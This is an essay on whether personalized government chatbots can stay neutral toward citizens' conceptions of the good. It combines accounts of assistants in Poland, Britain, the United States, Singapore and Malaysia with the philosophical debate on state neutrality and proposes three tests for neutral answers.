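# State neutrality and personalized government chatbots

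## What is a government assistant, and what would it mean to fit its advice to a person's values?

A government assistant is a chatbot, usually built on a language model, that a public body uses to answer citizens' questions or help them use services. A citizen types a question in her own words, such as how to register a birth or replace a lost card, and receives a short written answer that points to the relevant official pages. By autumn 2026, the governments of the United States, Britain, Poland, Malaysia and Singapore were each running or testing one.

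Public offices have long fitted their advice to a person's circumstances. For example, a clerk asks a parent how old her child is before suggesting a benefit. A language model can also fit its advice to a person's values, because the way she phrases a question often reveals something about her religion, politics or way of life.

Philosophers call a person's view of what makes a life worth living, whether religious, moral or a matter of lifestyle, her conception of the good. Many liberal theories and several constitutions commit the state to neutrality, which means it should not favour some permissible conceptions of the good over others, though theories differ on what counts as favouring. An assistant that describes options differently to religious and secular citizens might seem a plain breach of neutrality, but it might also seem more even-handed than one that gives everyone the same answer,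 since a single answer can suit some ways of life much better than others. To settle this, it helps to know what information the assistant has and which parts of its answer could change.

### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is in a piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training on a very large body of writing sets the numbers used in the calculation. On its own, a model would answer a question about benefits from its training text, which may be out of date or come from another country. Public bodies therefore combine the model with other software.

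When a question arrives, a search program retrieves the few passages that match it best from an index of official pages, a step called retrieval. The software then combines these passages, the operator's standing instructions (to answer only from the passages, keep it short and decline certain topics), the conversation so far and the new question into one long text. If the user has signed in, the software can add her earlier conversations or stored facts about her. The model writes its answer as a continuation of this text, and a filter may check the answer before it reaches the screen.

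Everything in the assembled text can affect the answer, including the citizen's own wording. If a parent mentions her parish while asking about nurseries, the model processes that detail in the same way as her child's age, whether or not anyone at the public body intended it to. The wording can also affect which pages the search step finds. A question phrased around a mother at home is more likely to match a page about home-care payments than one about nursery places, and the retrieved passages limit what the model can draw on. The operator's instructions can counteract or encourage these effects.

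Several parties therefore share responsibility for an answer. A company may have trained the model, while the public body writes the instructions, individual departments write the pages and the citizen asks the question. If an answer favours one way of life, any of these contributions could be the source.

### The assistants now in service or on trial

Existing systems differ a good deal in how much information they hold about the person asking. Poland's holds the least, by design. OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) describes a chatbot inside mObywatel, the state app in which Poles keep digital versions of their official documents. The chatbot uses PLLuM, a Polish language model, and runs on infrastructure that the project manages itself so that no outside supplier can read the conversations. It answers only from official documentation, and its designers built it to give no opinions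 or judgement-based advice. The system strips personally identifiable information from each message in several steps and does not link conversations to users, which prevents profiling.

Those privacy measures would probably not stop an assistant from fitting its advice to a person's values. A filter for personal information typically looks for names, addresses and identity numbers, so it would probably leave in a remark about wanting a child to grow up in the faith. That remark would be enough for a model to tailor its advice within that conversation. The ban on opinions limits this more, because an assistant that may only report what official documents contain has fewer ways to favor particular values, although it must still choose which document to mention first.

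Poles used the assistant 600,000 times in its first two months. Their ratings were mixed. Of the votes on individual answers, 62% were positive, but ratings of whole conversations were 44% good or very good and 44% bad or very bad. According to the OECD entry, part of the difficulty came from government documents, which were sometimes outdated and almost never in a consistent format. In response, the team restricted the assistant to sources that the Ministry of Digital Affairs controls. It plans to add more sources, a voice interface and help with filling in official forms.

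Britain's GOV.UK Chat is part of an app that collects information about its users. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) describes the chatbot as "a new experimental AI tool" and the app as a beta version intended to make dealings with government "more personalised and proactive". Users can save topics to the homepage, keep a record of the pages they have visited, and enter a postcode to add a link to their local council. These features serve the homepage and browsing. The guidance does not say that Chat uses any of them, so it is not enough evidence to call Chat personalized. But the data is in the same app as the chatbot, and a list of saved topics and visited pages can reveal a fair amount about how someone lives.

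Singapore was still beta testing its chatbot in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The agencies responsible, GovTech Singapore and the Public Service Division, stressed that it does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public.

The American system, America.gov, is the most ambitious of the group. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026. The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built it, and the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, operates it. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that it uses two commercial models, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The site opens with a chat box, draws on some 29,000 official websites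 and links to its sources. Users can also speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, or upload a letter from an agency and ask about it (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Its operators present the site as politically neutral. Associated Press reporters found that during the launch event it began declining political questions, including one about the 2020 election that it had already answered (ABC News, 2026, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*).

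For now, America.gov personalizes its answers based on what the user chooses to type. Users don't need an account, and the site encourages them to be specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". A parent who gives her state and her child's age can expect an answer for that state and age. *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) cites a Nextgov report that the site's privacy page promises no web tracking and no saved conversations.

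The plans go well beyond this. On launch day Trump also signed an executive order, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov", summarised in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*. The order calls for a single portal to federal services that uses Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, to confirm users' identities. It excludes tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, and the integration must comply with the Privacy Act, the main federal statute on government records about individuals. Kniep (2026) explains in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* that any other federal service with more than 100,000 users a year must connect, although telephone, postal and walk-in service must continue. A month earlier, the White House budget director had made Login.gov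 the standard sign-on for online public services in a memorandum to all agencies, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026).

Little of this had reached users by early November. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) found the site still "mainly a switchboard" that answers questions and links to agencies' own pages. Mary Bati, the design studio's chief information officer, said the Login.gov connection was one of the biggest parts of the second phase and expected online passport applications to start in December. She stressed that the State Department, not the studio, would decide those applications. Kniep puts the second phase in early 2027 and describes the site's preview videos. In one, a person enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, lets the site fetch her records, including her job history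 and military service, from Social Security, Veterans Affairs and Medicare. In another, a job seeker uploads a résumé and gets a list of matching federal openings.

At the launch, officials described a site that requires no login, while the order describes a portal "through which an individual may sign in". Bureaucracy Times, a blog that goes through the order section by section, offers a sensible reading in which general questions stay anonymous and people sign in when they want a service. The order also disclaims any "centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". But the blog points out that one credential would open records at many agencies, and that the order does not specify what logs the credential creates. The records can also reveal a person's values, because those an agency fetches for one purpose contain more than that purpose requires. A résumé may list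 years of volunteering for a church or a campaign, and if the software passes the whole document to the model, that history can shape the answer. Engineers can avoid this by passing on only the fields each service needs.

Malaysia's MyGOV AI Chat returned in August 2026 with features that can retrieve a user's personal government records, according to SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026). The United States is planning the same step. SoyaCincau's testers found that the chatbot could still get basic answers wrong, so access to a person's records doesn't guarantee good advice.

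None of these accounts shows an assistant that tailors its answers to values it has inferred. The personalization they document is based on facts, either the circumstances an American types in or the records a Malaysian allows the chatbot to fetch. Tailoring to values could still occur, because a model can adjust its answers to a person's wording without any announced feature or stored profile. An operator would have no way of knowing unless it had compared the answers to differently worded questions.

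### What tailoring relies on and what it changes

Tailoring means changing an answer because of something known or guessed about the person asking. The word covers practices that have little in common.

Suppose Ruth, who has a one-year-old daughter, asks a government assistant what childcare support exists. Her country offers a place in a subsidised nursery, a payment to parents who care for a child at home, and a place in a nursery run by a religious body. She qualifies for all three but can take only one. She writes that God has blessed the family with a daughter and that in her family mothers bring up the little ones. Helen asks the same assistant the same question. She lives in the same town as Ruth, has the same income and working hours, and has a partner in the same position and a daughter of the same age. But she writes that she has worked hard for her career and does not want it to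 stall.

Ruth's wording suggests a religious and traditional outlook, and Helen sounds career-minded. But Ruth may be using a family turn of phrase while planning to go back to work full time, and Helen may be devout. Neither has asked for advice that suits her outlook. Childcare is a good test because each option fits some views of family, work and faith better than others, and all of those views are permissible for a citizen to hold. Helping someone find the correct passport form doesn't raise this issue.

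An assistant could use four kinds of information about these parents. The first is eligibility facts, such as the child's age, the household's income and the place of residence. Each scheme's rules depend on these facts, so an answer that ignored them would be useless or wrong. The second is language and reading level, which affect whether a person can understand the answer at all. Alishani, Homburg and Velsberg, in *Public Encounters and Government Chatbots*, already describe government chatbots as fitting their language to citizens' communication styles. The third is declared values, which a person has stated to the assistant for use in its advice. Ruth would be declaring a value if she added that she would like a religious setting and asked the assistant to bear that in mind. The fourth is inferred values, which the system guesses from wording, history or records without being told. It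 would be inferring a value if it took Ruth's remark about mothers as a sign of what she wants from the state.

Real messages can be hard to classify. A postcode is an eligibility fact when the software uses it to find the local council, but evidence for an inferred value when the software uses it to guess the user's religion. A list of the data an assistant collects therefore doesn't show what kind of tailoring it does. If Ruth had written "we are a Catholic family" while explaining where she lives, she would have stated her religion without saying whether she wanted it to affect the advice, and the assistant would have to guess. Similarly, an assistant that echoes her talk of blessings may be matching her manner of speaking, treating her as a believer, or both.

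Which parts of an answer change is a separate question from what prompted the change. The invented answers below show, one element at a time, how much replies to Ruth and Helen could differ.

| What changes | Ruth's answer | Helen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Opens warmly on family life and the early years | Opens on the strain of combining work with a small child |
| Order | Home-care payment first, subsidised nursery last | Subsidised nursery first, home-care payment last |
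| Selection | Omits the subsidised nursery | Omits the home-care payment and the faith-run nursery |
| Stated facts | Asserts that one-year-olds do better at home | Asserts that one-year-olds do better in a nursery |
| Recommendation | Advises her to take the home-care payment | Advises her to take the nursery place |

If the assistant changes only its tone, both parents get the same information. If it changes which information it includes, Ruth may never learn of a nursery place she was entitled to and might have wanted. Changing the facts is worse in a different respect, because two contradictory claims about the same children cannot both be right, and a parent who trusts the official answer has no reason to check it. Stated facts can differ for innocent reasons, since two households with different incomes may qualify for different sums. But Ruth and Helen have the same income, so this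 could not explain a difference between their answers.

These elements also overlap. Order becomes selection when a long answer appears on a small screen and the reader stops after the first option. Selection can also act as a recommendation. When Scribner's outlet, Axios, asked the America.gov chatbot one of its own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice. It then listed methods that families typically follow, including Trump Accounts, the savings accounts for children that the administration promotes. Such a list steers a parent even when it follows a disclaimer. An operator could forbid its assistant to recommend anything and still leave Ruth and Helen with quite different ideas of what the state offers them.

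The four kinds of information and five kinds of change combine into twenty sorts of tailoring, many of them easy to judge. Leaving out a scheme for school pupils because of a child's age is ordinary competence, but it is very hard to defend, on any view of the state, changing a claim about child development to fit a guess about religion. The disputed cases lie between these. For instance, the assistant might list every option and state every fact correctly, but put the home-care payment first because of how Ruth wrote. Or Ruth might state her faith, ask which option suits it, and receive a recommendation from a public body.

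## What is state neutrality, and is the state bound by it?

Philosophers have meant different things by "neutrality", and whether a public body may put the home-care payment first because of how Ruth writes depends on what neutrality forbids. The modern debate grew out of the work of a few American liberals. In "Liberalism" (1978), Ronald Dworkin wrote that political decisions should be, as far as possible, "independent of any particular conception of the good life". Two years later, in *Social Justice in the Liberal State*, Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule that someone who holds power may not defend a decision by asserting that his view of the good is better than a fellow citizen's. Charles Larmore proposed a similar rule in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987). Koppelman (2014) quotes all three in *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality* and finds Dworkin's version the starkest.

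These rules limit the reasons a government may act on. They don't guarantee that every way of life will do equally well, or even that the government will help each equally. Much of the later debate has been about whether they should.

### Four versions of neutrality

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes versions of state neutrality by whether they require neutrality in officials' intentions, in the help or hindrance a policy gives, or in the policy's effects.

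Neutrality of aim forbids the state from adopting a policy in order to help or hinder a particular conception of the good. A town violates it by closing shops on Sundays so that more people will go to church, but not by closing them to give shop workers a common day off, even if church attendance rises as a result.

Neutrality of justification requires that the underlying reason for a policy not include a judgement about the worth of a conception of the good. Suppose a state gives medals to hermits because it considers solitude the highest form of life, but has no wish to produce more hermits. The policy violates neutrality of justification even though the state has no forbidden aim.

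A government might promote the majority's church purely because it expects believers to obey a state that shares their religion. Patten counts this policy as neutral in both aim and justification, because the officials ultimately want public order, and he takes this as evidence that both versions of neutrality are too permissive. His reading of "aim" is rather generous to the officials, since they did set out to strengthen a church. Steven Wall, a philosopher who defends perfectionism, describes a stricter formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), which bars the state from favouring one permissible conception of the good over another even as a means to a neutral end.

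Neutrality of effect forbids policies that leave some conceptions of the good more successful than others, compared with some baseline, unless the state makes up the difference. Success can mean having more adherents or being easier to live by. Suppose a town lets shops open on Sundays for everyone's convenience, and church attendance falls as a result. The town breaches neutrality of effect if it does nothing to compensate.

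Neutrality of treatment is Patten's own proposal. It requires the state's policies to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the officials' motives and whatever the policies' effects. Patten imagines a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%. The treatment is unequal even if the officials care only about revenue and nobody changes how they live. He also imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever make up a game. The authority has treated the two groups equally, although the softball players gain far more.

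A state can treat people equally in this sense through what Patten calls privatization, generic entanglement or evenhandedness. Under privatization, it leaves the matter to people's own choices under general rules, as it does with a free market in hobbies. Under generic entanglement, it provides something almost everyone values, such as a fire service that protects the synagogue along with every other building. Under evenhandedness, it gives different groups different things of comparable value, as when a town builds both a skateboard park and a swimming pool.

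Neutrality of treatment requires a way to measure what the state gives without looking at the results. Patten compares the state to a philanthropist with two worthy projects, who can give each the same sum or give each whatever would make them equally successful. The difference is clear enough with money, tax rates and permission to use a field, but less clear with advice, because there is no obvious unit for the help a sentence gives. DeVries (2020) objects more generally that states cannot avoid giving unequal advantages to different conceptions of the good, and that attempts to even out these advantages fail to respect citizens' moral equality, except in a limited set of cases where a lottery would be appropriate.

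### Why most defenders reject neutrality of effect

John Rawls, the most influential philosopher in this debate, held that his own theory was neutral in aim but not in effect, and most later defenders of neutrality agree. Neutrality of effect is hard to achieve because almost every policy has unequal effects, including the ones liberals consider most basic. Freedom of speech and religion puts dull or unpopular creeds at a disadvantage, since they would keep more members if people weren't free to leave. People whose ideals are expensive to pursue do worse under a fair distribution of income. Patten, who takes this argument from Will Kymlicka and Richard Arneson, observes that liberals see no need to compensate either group.

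He adds an argument about responsibility. People who have their fair share of resources should accept that some of the ends they might choose are harder to achieve than others. Otherwise, the town with the sports field would have to support cricket until it did as well as softball.

There is still a case for caring about effects. Patten admits that it is odd to call someone neutral who stands by while a bully beats up a weakling, and a state that treats everyone alike may preserve the advantages that popular ways of life already have. He also concedes that his position depends on a broader theory of justice that measures fairness by the resources people have, not by how well their lives go. Those who reject that theory will want to give some weight to equal success. Even those who accept it have reason to look at uneven effects, which may be the first sign that a policy had an improper aim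 or gave one group more help.

### The arguments for neutrality

Rawls described his theory as extending religious toleration to the rest of social life, and Ackerman made a similar claim about the religion clauses of the American constitution. Arneson, a critic of neutrality, also begins *Liberal neutrality on the good* with this idea. On the neutralist view, the state should stay out of all controversies about how to live for the same reason it stays out of religious ones.

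Koppelman thinks this gets the history wrong. American religious liberty rested on the belief that religion is valuable and that state control corrupts it, which is why the authorities excused Quakers and Mennonites from fighting in wars. He argues that a tradition that treats religion as a special good can't support the claim that the state must have no view of the good. He seems right, but this only shows that neutrality needs arguments of its own, of which four are common.

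The argument from equal respect, which Larmore developed, goes roughly as follows:

1. People can think and act on the basis of reasons, and respecting someone means engaging that ability.
2. The state therefore respects its citizens only if it can justify its principles to each of them as well as to the people in charge.
3. Citizens who disagree about the good cannot all accept a justification that ranks one conception above another.
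4. So the state should argue from common ground and set aside disputed views about how to live.

The argument is weakest where it moves from respecting people to deferring to their current beliefs, since people can change their minds. A government that openly favours one way of life and gives its reasons treats its citizens as able to follow an argument, so it may respect them while disagreeing with them. Martha Nussbaum replies that religious and ethical doctrines are so much a part of people's search for meaning that when the state denigrates a doctrine, it marks those who hold it as less worthy than other citizens.

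Her reply is persuasive for a faith that shapes someone's whole life, but much less so for a taste in sport. It also raises the question of how reasonable a view must be to earn this protection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents as a dilemma. If a view must stand up to new evidence and critical reflection, many common beliefs fail, and the state may disfavour them. If any sincere attempt to find meaning in life is enough, neutrality covers nearly everyone, but it no longer rests on respect for people's ability to reason. Neutralists would do better to accept the second option and base respect on equal membership of society, since officials should not show less respect to citizens who reason badly.

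A separate argument starts from disagreement. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) argues that reasonable people will hold different religious and moral doctrines because evidence is hard to weigh and people balance values differently. He calls these difficulties the burdens of judgment. The doctrines can't all be true, yet it is not unreasonable to hold any one of them. Someone who accepts this will also think it unreasonable to use political power to repress a reasonable doctrine she rejects.

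Repression is much stronger than a subsidy or advice, however, so the argument needs another premise to rule those out. Rawls's idea of public reason supplies one, at least for basic political questions. Under this idea, citizens should justify political power to one another with reasons drawn from political values they share, whatever their religion or philosophy.

Critics reply that people disagree about justice too. If disagreement is a reason for the state to take no position on the good life, it is also a reason to take no position on property and punishment, which no state can do. Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of Rawls's approach, answers this "asymmetry objection" by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* retells his example of Mike and Sara, who argue about recreational drugs. Mike appeals to the word of God, while Sara is an atheist who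 thinks morality covers only how we treat other people. Quong calls their disagreement foundational because they share no standard that could settle it. Two people who both see society as a fair system of cooperation, but rank liberty and equality differently, do have a common standard to argue from.

Quong replied to Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that reasonable disagreements about justice are always of this milder kind "by definition", because he counts people as reasonable only if they share that picture of society. This makes his reply consistent but leaves open how many actual citizens are reasonable in this sense. A simpler reason for treating the two subjects differently is that a state must have some rule about who owns what, but it can often do without a view on whether a religious life is better than a secular one.

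The argument from autonomy is that a life goes well only if the person living it endorses the values that guide it. Kymlicka described this as leading one's life from the inside. If that is right, a state that steers people towards activities they don't value doesn't benefit them, and may draw them away from things they do value. Religious worship is the best example, since worshipping without belief seems to do a person no good. But other cases are less clear. Someone with no opinion about art might visit a museum because of a tax break and benefit from the visit.

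A more basic objection is that the argument depends on the kind of view it is supposed to avoid. A speaker quoted in the conference report *Liberal Neutrality Conference* pointed out that the belief that a good life must be freely chosen is itself a controversial view of the good life. Patten answers this effectively by arguing that neutrality can rest on values that are not neutral, just as the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. His answer shows that neutrality is not incoherent, but it doesn't defend the argument against people who value autonomy and think the state should promote it, who turn out to be neutrality's strongest opponents.

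A final argument for neutrality rests on distrust of officials. They may well be wrong about which lives are good, and may use the power to promote good lives to reward their friends. They can avoid these dangers by not promoting any conception of the good. Perfectionists answer that officials also make mistakes about justice, and that legal rights can check abuses in both cases. But legal rights can check an abuse only if someone notices it, which is easier with a law or a budget than with what an official says to one citizen at a counter. The argument from distrust therefore depends on circumstances, but it is strong where the state knows little about a person's life and few people can see what the state is doing.

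### The perfectionist case and Quong's reply

Perfectionists believe that some ways of life really are better than others and that the state may act on this. Some say that it must, a distinction Tahzib (2019) draws. Most don't have a single ideal in mind. A perfectionist can believe that there are many good ways to live, which nobody can rank against each other, and still think that some lives are a waste.

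Joseph Raz made the best-known case against state neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The book joined liberalism to perfectionism, which had traditionally been opposed, according to the introduction to *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, an article by his former student Wall. Raz agreed with the neutralists that people should be the authors of their own lives, at least under modern conditions. He argued that this requires the mental abilities to choose, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. The options have to be worth choosing, because Raz saw no value in an autonomous choice of something bad. He therefore thought the state should use taxes and subsidies to keep valuable options available, while respecting the liberties that protect people's independence. He also warned that strict neutrality could endanger much that people cherish in their culture.

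Patten doubts that the danger is common. Complex societies offer thousands of options without official help, and Raz wrote in a later essay that just about all societies probably have an acceptable range of options. For Raz, the serious problem is that many societies deny that range to groups such as foreigners and the poor. Removing those barriers requires redistribution and laws against discrimination, neither of which breaches neutrality.

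Other perfectionists dispute that state encouragement is a special threat to freedom. In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher observes that every government shapes its citizens' preferences, whether it means to or not, because its policies make some choices cheaper or more familiar than others. If unintended influence is compatible with autonomy, he argues, intended influence of the same kind should be too. He has a point about autonomy, since a tax leaves a person with the same options whether or not its influence was intended. But intention can still matter to how the state regards the person, and Quong focuses on this.

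Arneson raises a different objection, that neutrality can forbid policies that help some people and harm no one. Suppose a windfall lets the state subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. The subsidy keeps opera alive and benefits people who love it, and it is hard to say who has been wronged.

In reply, Quong tells Marshall that promoting the good can be objectionable even without coercion. In his view, you treat someone paternalistically when you try to benefit her partly because you doubt her ability to decide well for herself. Subsidies for worthwhile activities are often paternalistic in this sense. If they already have their fair share of rights and resources, the most likely reason to subsidize good options is that officials expect citizens to choose badly. Quong thinks this insults competent adults, but he allows that strong enough reasons can justify it.

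Quong also thinks Raz's position is unstable. Raz opposes locking people up to stop them making bad choices because prison takes away good options as well. But if the government hypnotised people so that they never even considered watching Michael Bay films, no good option would disappear, and the policy would still be appallingly illiberal. If Raz objects that hypnosis is manipulative, Quong replies that many subsidies are too. That comparison is a stretch, because someone offered a cheaper opera ticket can still notice the price and stay at home, unlike someone who has been hypnotised. The comparison works better for influence that people don't notice.

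Quong's argument about legitimacy is sounder. Raz held that someone has authority over you if you would act on the reasons that apply to you better by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. At the scene of an accident, a doctor who knows what to do can have this kind of authority over bystanders, because they have a duty to help the victims. But suppose you ought to stop watching repeats of a sitcom and learn chess, and your aunt is better than you at making such decisions. She still has no authority over how you spend your evenings, because your reasons for learning chess are none of her business. Quong concludes that political authority extends only to duties of justice, so a government that is right about how someone should live is not thereby entitled to direct them.

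Perfectionists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that it is no insult to assume people sometimes make mistakes about the good, just as it is no insult to enforce a disputed view of justice. A state might also support science or art on the grounds that great work matters in itself, without judging anyone's ability to choose. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account of paternalism makes impossible demands on us if we also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. These replies show that promoting the good need not be insulting, but they are less successful when officials address a particular adult who has not asked for their opinion and nudge her towards the life they think is better for her.

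Patten's argument for neutrality works even if officials mean no insult and are right about what is good. If a town spends tax money on an expensive lacrosse centre and builds nothing comparable for anyone else, residents who don't care for lacrosse are paying for other people's hobby. This is unfair to them even though they could take up lacrosse, because they care about having a fair chance to pursue the aims they actually have. Patten calls this a fair opportunity for self-determination.

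The same goes for worthier causes than lacrosse. No campaign to improve people's lives converts everyone. Those it fails to convert still pay for it, and their way of life may become more expensive and less rewarding if many of their friends give it up. So the people who were worst off to begin with, by the perfectionist's own standards, end up even worse off.

Patten treats neutrality as a *pro tanto* duty, meaning one that always counts but can be outweighed. For example, a small subsidy that saved opera from disappearing might be justified, because the unfairness would be slight and the benefit large. The duty counts for more where religion, family, sexuality or art is at stake, because commitments in these areas are often central to a person's life or feel to her like obligations. It does not protect every conception of the good, because someone who wants to stop others from living as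 they choose cannot demand in the name of self-determination that the state accommodate this wish.

The most defensible answer seems to be that neutrality binds the state on some questions but not all. An absolute ban on judgements about the good is very hard to justify, and Koppelman's *The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2009) calls the ideal of neutrality unsustainable at its most abstract. But the article also insists that governments can go wrong by taking positions on questions they should leave alone. The arguments from fairness, respect and distrust each help to identify those questions.

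Some perfectionists would reach the same result in the case of Ruth and Helen. Wall has proposed a restricted principle of neutrality, which says that a state that promotes the good should evenly support the ideals of the good in its society when there are several that reason cannot rank. Raising a small child at home and combining a career with a nursery place seem to be two such ideals. A perfectionist could reply that one is better, but defending that claim would take a good deal of argument.

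### Constitutional essentials or all state action?

If neutrality applies only to the basic structure of the state, it does not cover most of what public offices tell citizens. Few people would call the order of options in a childcare leaflet a constitutional question, for example. Rawls seems to have limited neutrality in a similar way, because in one passage he confines the demands of public reason to "constitutional essentials" and matters of basic justice, such as the right to vote and freedom of conscience.

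Quong rejects the restriction because he thinks the only proper function of political power is to secure just conditions between free and equal people. Claims about justice must meet the test of public reason, so on his view everything the state does must meet it. Gerald Gaus reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that coercion always needs a justification and that every exercise of political power is coercive, even when it has nothing to do with the constitution. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* sets out and criticises his argument.

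Rawls's limit is too tight, even if we reject such a narrow view of the state's purposes and such a broad view of coercion. The lacrosse centre is far from a constitutional essential, but it is still unfair. The limit makes more sense if neutrality is an absolute prohibition, because forbidding every judgement about the good in every decision about parks would be excessive. It is unnecessary if other considerations can outweigh the duty to be neutral. The duty can then apply to everything a public body does, and weigh little in a decision about flower beds and a lot in one about faith schools.

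Even someone who keeps the restriction should be uneasy about public offices that treat religious and secular citizens differently, because freedom of conscience is one of Rawls's constitutional essentials.

The duty of neutrality falls on the state, not on everyone. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls says public reason does not apply to the media or to what he calls the background culture, which includes churches, clubs and universities. A parish newsletter may tell mothers that their place is at home with their children, but a benefits office may not, because it acts for citizens of every faith and spends their money.

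### Coercion, encouragement and information

A public office that gives advice doesn't force anyone to do anything, so some arguments for neutrality seem weaker here, especially those that start from the wrongness of coercion. One reply is that advice is indirectly coercive because taxes pay for it. This is true, but it adds little support for neutrality, because an extra sentence in an answer costs taxpayers practically nothing. And if cost were the only objection, there would be no objection to Arneson's free opera.

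The better reasons for extending state neutrality to encouragement apply even when no one is coerced. Quong's objection to paternalism applies to an official who presses an unwanted view of the good life on someone, however politely. The state can also tell people, through its public messages, that they matter less than others. Patten gives the example of a state that denies marriage to same-sex couples. He thinks the denial harms them partly through what it expresses about their standing.

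In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin accepted that nobody can escape the influence of other people's examples and exhortations, but he thought this influence should come from the free choices of millions of people, not from a majority that uses the state to spread its ideals. Wall (2017) reports in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* that some contemporary Kantians think state action, whether coercive or not, must be necessary to secure citizens' independence from one another.

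So neutrality covers encouragement, though the objection to advice is usually weaker than the objection to a fine, because people can ignore advice. It also matters how openly the state encourages a way of life. The best perfectionist answer to the argument from respect was that a government may favour a way of life if it gives citizens its reasons. An official who quietly leaves out an option, or puts it at the bottom of a list in the hope that the reader will stop early, gives no reasons, so citizens have none to dispute. Steering people this way therefore fails to respect them even on the perfectionist's account.

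Wall distinguishes state action that helps people make their own decisions from action that steers them towards particular pursuits. Accurate information about what exists, who qualifies and what each choice would involve belongs with the first. Telling a parent about a subsidised nursery does not promote careers over motherhood, even if it leads some mothers to go back to work. The office would breach neutrality if it mentioned the nursery to get mothers back to work because it thought less of life at home, or if it publicised nurseries but not the home-care payment. This leaves open whether neutral information must also be the same for everyone.

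### What the state need not be neutral about

A state that is neutral about the good can still take sides on justice. Dworkin, as quoted by a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, distinguishes ethics, which is about which lives are good or bad for a person to lead, from morality, which is about how people should treat one another. The state can ban burglary without judging whether burglars lead good lives. Bui argues in *Dworkinian Liberalism & Gay Rights* that a liberal state that is neutral about ethics in this sense need not be neutral about moral values. An adviser may therefore tell a landlord that he must not turn away tenants because of their religion, even if he sincerely believes it is right to.

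Neutrality also does not require the state to be agnostic about facts. If the evidence shows that a vaccine prevents measles, a health service may say so to parents whose religion teaches otherwise. Some of them may find their faith harder to keep as a result, but most neutralists accept unequal effects of this kind. The service is acting on the evidence and the danger of measles, without judging the worth of a religious life.

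Claims about how to live often mix facts with values, and an official has to separate the two. The claim that one-year-olds do better in a nursery is an example. Researchers can measure vocabulary at age three, and if nursery children knew more words, a public body could report that to every parent. But whether those children are doing better also depends on how much vocabulary matters compared with, say, time with a parent or an upbringing in the family's faith. Parents disagree about that because they disagree about what a good life is.

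## Does neutrality require the same answer for everyone?

Ruth and Helen qualify for the same three childcare schemes, and a neutral public body takes no view on whose idea of family life is better. It still has to decide whether to give them the same answer, give them the same facts but let the presentation vary, or try to help each equally well with what she wants to do. An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail another.

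### Three tests

Suppose that both parents ask what childcare support exists. Write the assistant's answer as A(f, v), where f stands for the relevant facts, such as the child's age and the family's income, and v stands for the values of the person who asks. The same-answer test requires that values make no difference. For any two sets of values v and v′,

A(f, v) = A(f, v′)

A parent with a higher income may still get a different answer, because her f is different. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define what they call uniform neutrality in nearly the same way, as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). This means that a system M responds to an input x in about the same way whether its background information about the user is K or L. The approximate sign is sensible because a language model's wording is partly random, so the same person may get a differently phrased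 answer when asking twice. Differences of that size shouldn't count as a failure.

The same-options test fixes only the content. Let C(a) be the set of facts and options that an answer a states. The test requires

C(A(f, v)) = C(A(f, v′))

The assistant may put the home-care payment first for Ruth and last for Helen, as long as both learn about all three schemes and read the same claims about each. Any assistant that passes the same-answer test also meets these conditions.

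The equal-service test concerns what the answer does for the person. Let S(a, f, v) be how well an answer a helps someone with facts f and values v to pursue her own aims, as she sees them. The test requires

S(A(f, v), f, v) = S(A(f, v′), f, v′)

If a standard page scores 9 out of 10 for Helen and 4 for Ruth, it fails the test, even though both read the same words. Nobody has such a scale, and comparing how well advice serves people with different aims is hard even in principle. Rough signs include whether the answer mentions the option a person would choose on reflection and how long she has to look for it. The test also needs a minimum standard, because otherwise two equally useless answers would pass.

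In the table below, Ruth really does want to bring her daughter up at home and in her faith, and Helen really does want to go back to work.

| What the assistant tells them | Same-answer | Same-options | Equal-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get one plain list of the three schemes | Pass | Pass | Pass, if each can find and compare what she needs equally easily |
| Both get one page written for parents returning to work, with the home-care payment in the last line | Pass | Pass | Fail, because Ruth has to search for her option |
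| Both get all three schemes, in an order that follows each parent's outlook | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Each gets only the schemes that fit her outlook | Fail | Fail | Pass, until one of them has second thoughts |
| Both get all three schemes, with a note on which suits a religious upbringing, time at home or full-time work | Pass | Pass | Pass |

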